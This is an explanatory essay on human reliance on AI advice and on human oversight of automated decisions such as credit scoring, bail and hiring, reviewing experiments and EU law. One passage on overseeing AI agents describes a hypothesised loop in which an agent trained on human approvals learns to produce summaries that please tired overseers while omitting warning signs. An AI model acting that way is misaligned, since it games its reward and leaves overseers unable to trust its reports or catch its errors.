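Other designers try to make people think for themselves, a technique known as cognitive forcing. They might require the loan officer to record a decision before the score appears. Ventura and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos as evidence that cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance and can improve joint performance even when explanations are available.

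Later results suggest that having people answer before they see the AI's advice only partly corrects misplaced reliance. Most of the behavioural experiments on reliance already do this, and participants still give up right answers for wrong ones. In the Anthropic trial, analysts often dropped their own view when the agent disagreed, although the trial had not required them to commit to that view beforehand.

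Committing to an answer may also make people stubborn. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. They estimated that people whose own answer conflicted with the AI's rejected wrong advice 80% of the time but accepted right advice only 34% of the time. The AI was usually right, so this resistance caused more errors than it prevented. Forcing people to commit first could therefore be the wrong remedy where under-reliance is the bigger problem. The officer also has to assess every application in full, so the system saves them no time.

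### Showing less of the score

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose giving people less detail about the AI's prediction. Suppose the AI gives an applicant a 58% chance of repaying. If a good loan earns as much as a bad one loses, the bank should lend to anyone above 50%. But an officer who gives the score too little weight may refuse an applicant at 58%. If the screen shows only that the score is above 50%, the officer cannot tell this applicant from one at 95%, and is more likely to approve both.

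An officer who weighed the score perfectly would gain nothing from this, since hiding information from someone who uses it well can only do harm. Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory is that most people do not use it well, and that the best single cut-off is roughly the one a sensible lender would apply with nothing but the AI's score to go on. If a default loses *L* and a repaid loan earns *G*, that lender should approve when the chance of repayment exceeds

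*L* / (*L* + *G*)

With equal stakes this is 50%. If a default costs five times what a good loan earns, it is 5/6, or about 83%.

They tested the idea on 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors, who judged simplified versions of real applications and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. Some had no AI, some saw the AI's full probability, and the rest saw only whether it was above a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%. The 50% cut-off worked best, as the theory predicted. People in that group were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the full probability and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They were also about 7% faster than those who saw the full probability.

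Remedies rarely save time as well as improve accuracy, but this setting was favourable because the applications contained nothing useful that the AI had not already taken into account. The gain of 4 points closed 40% of the gap to the best possible decisions, so the bank could have gained roughly another 6 points by applying the cut-off automatically. The coarsened display also hides the difference between a score of 51% and one of 95%, which matters when an officer knows something the AI does not, such as that the applicant has just lost their job.

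The benefit may not extend to other tasks or people either. Dreyfuss and Hoong cite a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and others (2025) in which coarsening did no better than showing the full probability. Among the loan specialists, men gained almost four times as much from AI help as women, apparently because the men were more willing to follow the AI's advice.

### Independent answers and a tie-breaker

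Berger and colleagues remove the AI's advice. A person and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer is the decision. If not, a second person judges the case and settles it.

A bank could ask a colleague to review a loan application only when the loan officer and the system disagree. The result would always be the same as a majority vote among the two people and the system, but the colleague would have to work only when there was a tie. If the officer and the system both recommend approval, the bank lends. If the officer wrongly recommends rejection but the system and the colleague favour approval, the bank still lends, and the officer never has to admit to being wrong. But if the officer correctly recommends rejection and the system and the colleague both miss the same warning sign, the bank makes a bad loan.

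Let *h* be the accuracy of each person and *a* that of the AI. If all three make their mistakes independently, the accuracy of the procedure is

*ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two terms cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one.

| | Each person | AI alone | Cases needing a second person | Procedure |
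|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officers | 74% | 80% | 36% | 86% |
| Same officers, better AI | 74% | 95% | 28% | 91% |
| Fake hotel reviews | 51% | 87% | 49% | 69% |

In the first row, the procedure is more accurate than either the officers or the AI. In the second, it is less accurate than the AI alone, because two officers can outvote a much more accurate AI. With officers who are right 74% of the time, this happens once the AI's accuracy passes about 89%. The third row uses the accuracies from one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, in which people could barely tell fake reviews from real ones, so their votes were close to random.

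Across the ten datasets, with over 41,000 human decisions, the procedure was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and did worse in three, all on the hotel reviews.

The gain came from correcting under-reliance. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who were shown the AI's advice accepted it. But when the AI was wrong and the first person right, the tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who saw the advice. People tend to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI, so the formula's assumption that their errors are independent does not hold. Compared with showing people the advice, the procedure was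 10.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, the procedure was more accurate on average. It would still do more harm than good if missing an AI error were more than about three times as harmful as overruling a correct answer.

Separate answers can still rest on the same evidence, so people can still count that evidence twice, as the radiologists did. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour, 2026) reports MIT research in which this mistake made decisions with AI worse.

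Berger and colleagues calculated what the procedure would have done by recombining answers that people had already given alone, rather than running it live. In a real bank, the second officer would know that being asked meant there was a disagreement, and might guess who was on which side. The first officer might also take less care, knowing that the system would flag most mistakes.

### Beliefs, attention and procedure

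| Remedy | What it acts on | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Beliefs about the advice | Reading and checking it, on every case |
| Probability | Beliefs about the advice | Very little |
| Disclosed limits | Beliefs about the system | One briefing |
| Answering first | Attention to the case | A full judgement on every case |
| Coarsened score | Beliefs, by hiding detail | About 7% less than the full score |
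| Independent answers | Procedure | A full judgement on every case, plus a second on 22% to 49% |

Probabilities and briefings, the easiest remedies to introduce, had little effect until the designers adjusted the numbers to allow for how people misread them. Explanations had larger effects but helped mainly where people could check them. Coarsening and the tie-breaker have the best evidence of raising accuracy, and neither requires people to get better at spotting bad advice. Both worked mostly by getting people to accept more of the AI's correct answers, so they suit an organisation whose staff ignore good advice better than one whose staff approve everything.

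Whether a new procedure is worthwhile can depend on how much time it takes. MIT Solve estimates that screening its 2,900 applications by hand in 2025 would have taken over 190 hours, and says that its AI tool halved this. If people judged every application unaided and called in a second person as often as in the ten datasets, the work would take roughly 230 to 280 hours instead of 95. A few more correct decisions in every hundred may justify the extra time in cancer screening, but few lenders would accept it for small loans.

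## Can human overseers check automated decisions?

Human oversight is any arrangement that lets a person understand, monitor, correct or stop an automated decision. A bank may have a loan officer review its automated credit scores to make better decisions, or to be able to tell applicants and regulators that a person could stop a bad one.

Mayer and colleagues defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor" that party. This definition fits oversight poorly, because an overseer's job is to monitor. An officer who fully trusts the scoring system has little reason to check it.

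### Trust and control

Under this definition, people can trust someone and still check their work. A bank manager can trust a cashier and count the till every evening, as long as the manager would be willing to rely on the cashier without the count. In a 2007 follow-up to the 1995 article, Schoorman, Mayer and Davis treated trust and control as two ways of dealing with risk, which an organisation can combine. If the perceived risk is greater than the trust, a control system can close the gap by lowering the risk.

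In the 1995 model, a person acts when trust exceeds perceived risk, or *T* > *R*. If controls remove an amount *C* of that risk, the condition becomes

*T* > *R* − *C*

Suppose trust and risk could be measured on the same scale, and an officer's trust in a new scoring system was 4 while the risk of using it for a large business loan was 6. The officer would not use the system, because the risk exceeds the trust. If a colleague's second review lowered the risk to 3, the officer would use it. This control substitutes for the trust the officer lacks. It may also help build trust later, because the officer can learn from the results of using the system.

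If the second review removed all the risk, even an officer with very little trust in the system would use it. Schoorman and colleagues expected such strong controls to prevent trust from developing, much as strict company rules stop staff from learning about a manager. If a colleague corrects every bad score without telling the officer, the officer may never find out how many there were.

This may not matter, because a bank does not need its overseers to trust the system. It should worry more about an officer who comes to trust the system and stops checking. Managers and applicants may still count on the review to reduce their risk, unaware that *C* has fallen to zero.

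### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In these two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

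A bank cannot necessarily avoid Article 22 by having an officer sign each refusal, because under the SCHUFA judgment a credit score counts as the decision if it plays a determining role. Without this rule, the credit agency could have said that it only prepared the decision, while the bank, which made the decision, usually could not explain how the agency had calculated the score. Counting how often officers override scores would not settle whether a score plays a determining role, since an officer may examine a file properly and agree with the score.

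*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, override that output, stop the system safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on automated output. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations using high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

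These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The earlier date applies to credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. Systems already in use when the duties take effect are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that installs a scoring system before 2 December 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore keep using it without having to meet Article 14.

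Article 14 describes what overseers must be able to do, but does not set a test of whether they catch errors. In a policy brief on the draft Act, Walter (2023) argued that human overseers should be used only where they are proven to prevent harm in the case at hand. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that adding a person does not in itself ensure better outcomes, and should not be used to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

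Awareness of automation bias may not help much either, since briefings about a skin cancer AI barely changed how people rated its predictions. Article 14 also names no other cognitive bias, though professionals may be more prone to others.

### Civil servants and police officers

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias, though they may still have followed bad advice from either source.

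The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. An overseer who behaves this way is more likely to accept errors that match a stereotype than other errors.

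The third experiment, with civil servants, again found no automation bias, but it found no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits affair, which may have made officials unusually alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not hold once that alertness fades.

Selten (2021) tested 124 Dutch police officers with a mock algorithm and also found no automation bias. The officers seemed more prone to confirmation bias, trusting advice when it agreed with what they already thought. Overseers with this bias are of little use when they make the same mistake as the algorithm, and they may reject good advice when they disagree with it.

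### A judge with and without recommendations

Experiments with invented cases do not show how professionals behave when their decisions have real consequences. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation about bail. Imai and colleagues had used this trial to look for effects of earlier cases on later ones. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

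The algorithm, called the Public Safety Assessment, scores the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. A formula then combines the scores with local policy and recommends either release without payment or cash bail, which requires the person to deposit money with the court.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
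|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

After seeing the recommendation, the judge still departed from it in about a quarter of cases, mostly to be more lenient. Seeing it raised the judge's agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points and barely changed the overall use of cash bail.

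Ben-Michael and colleagues wanted to find out whether the recommendations improved the judge's decisions, but nobody can observe how a person who had to pay bail would have behaved if released without it. Banks face the same problem with applicants they refuse. Random assignment partly solves this problem. For example, a bank could hide the score from its officers on 1,000 randomly chosen applications and show it on another 1,000.

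| | Approved and repaid | Approved and defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Score hidden | 540 | 60 |
| Score shown | 565 | 55 |

Because assignment was random, both groups should contain about the same number of good borrowers. If 25 more good borrowers got loans when officers saw the score, officers refused about 25 fewer. Defaults also fell by 5, so seeing the score prevented about 30 errors, apart from chance differences between the groups. The bank can work this out without knowing how many good borrowers it refused in either group.

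By this method, the recommendations made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. Following the algorithm automatically would have been worse, because it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often, especially on non-white people, without clearly catching more of those who went on to miss court or commit crimes. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, also made harsher decisions than the judge when given the same facts.

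The trial is therefore good evidence for human judgement, but it does little to show that human oversight makes an algorithm useful. The judge rejected many of the algorithm's harsh recommendations, but decided about as well without seeing any of them. The data cover around 40% of the trial's cases, and another court might have a better algorithm or a less careful judge. *Man and Machine (2026)*, a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

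### Lenders and recruiters

Oversight can also fail when professionals often reject an AI's advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre report an experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. As borrowers, they received a stake worth about €4.30, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back. As workers, they added up numbers for five minutes. The researchers then trained AI models to predict the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly, while the "fair" models ignored both attributes.

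Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if the applicants they chose had done well. About a third worked without AI, a third saw grades from a fair model and a third saw grades from a generic model. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed their preference for women but not for Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. The professionals followed the fair and the discriminatory models about equally, so their oversight did not screen out the discrimination.

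Participants did not follow either AI model closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, though most would have earned more by always following the AI. This weak influence still turned a preference for women into one for men, because the generic AI pushed their choices in the same direction in case after case. A bank whose officers often disagree with a system could therefore wrongly conclude that they are filtering out its bias.

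Participants made 12 choices for a few euros, so the experiment cannot show how a lender with a legal duty not to discriminate would behave. Interviews with 13 participants suggest that discrimination could be worse in a workplace, because they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the research, says that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. This is consistent with the experiment, in which participants still preferred Germans when the AI was fair.

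Overseers succeed in some settings. The Parliament Magazine cites child welfare staff who corrected an algorithm's errors and drivers who took over from automated cars in dangerous situations. The same article describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. Requiring human oversight therefore guarantees very little unless someone has tested the overseers with the system they will oversee.

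### Does oversight legitimise flawed systems?

In a 2022 critique, Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. He argues that people cannot do what most of these policies expect of them. The policies therefore make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because having a person involved seems to take care of the risk. Vendors and agencies can then blame that person when something goes wrong.

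This argument applies even when overseers are diligent. In the Dane County trial, the judge often corrected the algorithm, but the court still had no evidence that using it improved decisions. Citing the judge as a safeguard would not have shown whether it did.

Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and approve or reject it. Under this process, the officials behind Robodebt would have faced hard questions before they sent the first letter. But officials who had misled Cabinet and the Ombudsman could have misled a public review too, so the reviewers would need their own access to the evidence.

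Defenders of oversight can reply that accuracy is only part of its purpose. A named person can be asked for reasons and held responsible, and an applicant who believes a decision is wrong needs someone with the power to change it. An officer can also hear facts missing from the form, such as an illness that caused two missed payments. This defence is strongest for appeals, because the people affected help find the errors.

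In the earlier example, a system made 2,000 recommendations and was right 99% of the time, and reviewing every case did more harm than good. Suppose instead that the reviewer sees only appeals, and that all 20 errors are wrongful refusals. If 10 of the 20 wrongly refused applicants appeal, along with 40 whom the system rightly refused, one appeal in five is justified. The same reviewer would correct 5 errors and make 2 new ones.

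The other 10 wrongly refused applicants get no help. They may not know that a score was involved or, like many Robodebt recipients, may lack the time or documents to challenge it. An appeal route is also a poor defence against discrimination, because applicants cannot tell how the bank treated everyone else.

### Overseeing AI agents

A scoring system gives the officer one output to check. An AI agent might instead collect an applicant's documents, contact the employer, run the score and draft the decision, producing far more material than the officer could read. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing such agents gradually makes people worse at it.

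In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more an industrial machine does, the less its operator practises the work and knows about the current situation. The operator is then least prepared when the machine fails and a person has to take over. People who oversee AI agents also have to approve one step after another, and may stop reading what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues describe software developers who treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes the tests.

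A decline in scrutiny could also change the agent. Suppose a tired officer approves any case summary that reads well. If the developer counts each approval as a success and trains the agent on it, the agent will learn to write more summaries that read well and contain less that would make an officer hesitate. Officers then have even less reason to look closely, and their next approvals are less reliable as evidence. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk rather than an observed effect.

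Theirs is a position paper and reports no new experiment. Some of its evidence comes from studies of people who use AI to do a task, such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Reviewing someone else's work may preserve more skill than handing over one's own, or it may preserve less because the reviewer never has to produce anything. Researchers would have to test overseers' unaided skill before and after months of overseeing to find out.

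Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines does not show that they will adapt to overseeing agents, because a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the work is under way. They accept that better explanations and records would help, but note that using them takes the same attention and expertise that are at risk, and that no screen design cures fatigue. They also doubt that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary, since nobody has demonstrated such agents and training that relies on human approval inherits the faults of the people approving.

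### What a loan officer would need

A loan officer's review can add something only if the officer has information that the system did not use. If the officer sees only the score, the reasons for it and the form the system used, any disagreement mostly comes from weighing the same evidence differently. The bank could let the officer see payslips or speak to the applicant. It could also have the officer assess the application without seeing the score, so that the score does not influence the officer's judgment.

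The officer also needs time to use this information. Someone who handles 60 applications in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each. If a proper assessment takes half an hour, that person can do only 14 a day, fewer than a quarter of the total. A bank that will not hire four times as many officers would do better to have them examine a selection properly than glance at everything. The selection should include appeals, cases close to the cut-off and some chosen at random, because otherwise nobody would look at wrong decisions that are far from the cut-off and not appealed.

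Officers need the authority to override the system in practice as well as in the software, and they will not use it if a bad override gets them into trouble. The bank could ask for a written reason and judge officers on the quality of their reasons and results, so that one default does not count against them. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that nobody oversee decisions they benefit from. For example, an officer who earns a bonus for each loan should not check the system's approvals.

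Officers also need the feedback that the 1995 model depends on, but in lending it comes late or not at all. A bank can provide some sooner by planting known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, using fictional applications with wrong recommendations. Suppose it mixes 40 of them into 2,000 real cases and the officer catches 24. The officer learns the same day which ones they missed, and the bank learns that the catch rate is about 60%, give or take 15 percentage points. If the system is right 99% of the time, the real cases would contain only about 20 errors, most of which nobody would identify. But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the test may overstate how many real errors the officer catches.

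The bank should also measure the quality of overrides, not only their number. Suppose an officer approves 50 applicants below the cut-off, for whom the score predicts a default rate of 15%, and 4 of them default instead of the expected 7 or 8. The officer may have judged well, but a result at least this good would happen by chance about one time in nine. The bank would need to pool many officers' overrides to be sure. When officers want to refuse applicants above the cut-off, the bank can check their judgement only by granting some of those loans anyway.

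Banks can also watch for warning signs, such as officers spending less time on each case while approving just as many. Mitchell and colleagues caution that this is workplace surveillance, and that people change their behaviour to suit what is measured. Officers who know the bank counts overrides may override a few harmless scores to look attentive.

Some failures are invisible to any single reviewer, even a well-supported one. Discrimination like that in the Joint Research Centre's experiment appears only when someone compares outcomes across many applicants. The bank therefore needs auditors who report to neither the lending department nor the vendor to review final decisions regularly, including the officers' overrides. These auditors also need the power to suspend the system, since rulings on individual cases did not stop Robodebt.

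If these measurements show that officers make the system's decisions worse, the bank should stop having them review every case and move them to appeals and audits. It would then have to treat the decisions as automated under Article 22, find an exception that permits them and give applicants the safeguards the law requires for that exception. Applicants would at least know that no one had checked their case and that they would have to ask for a review.
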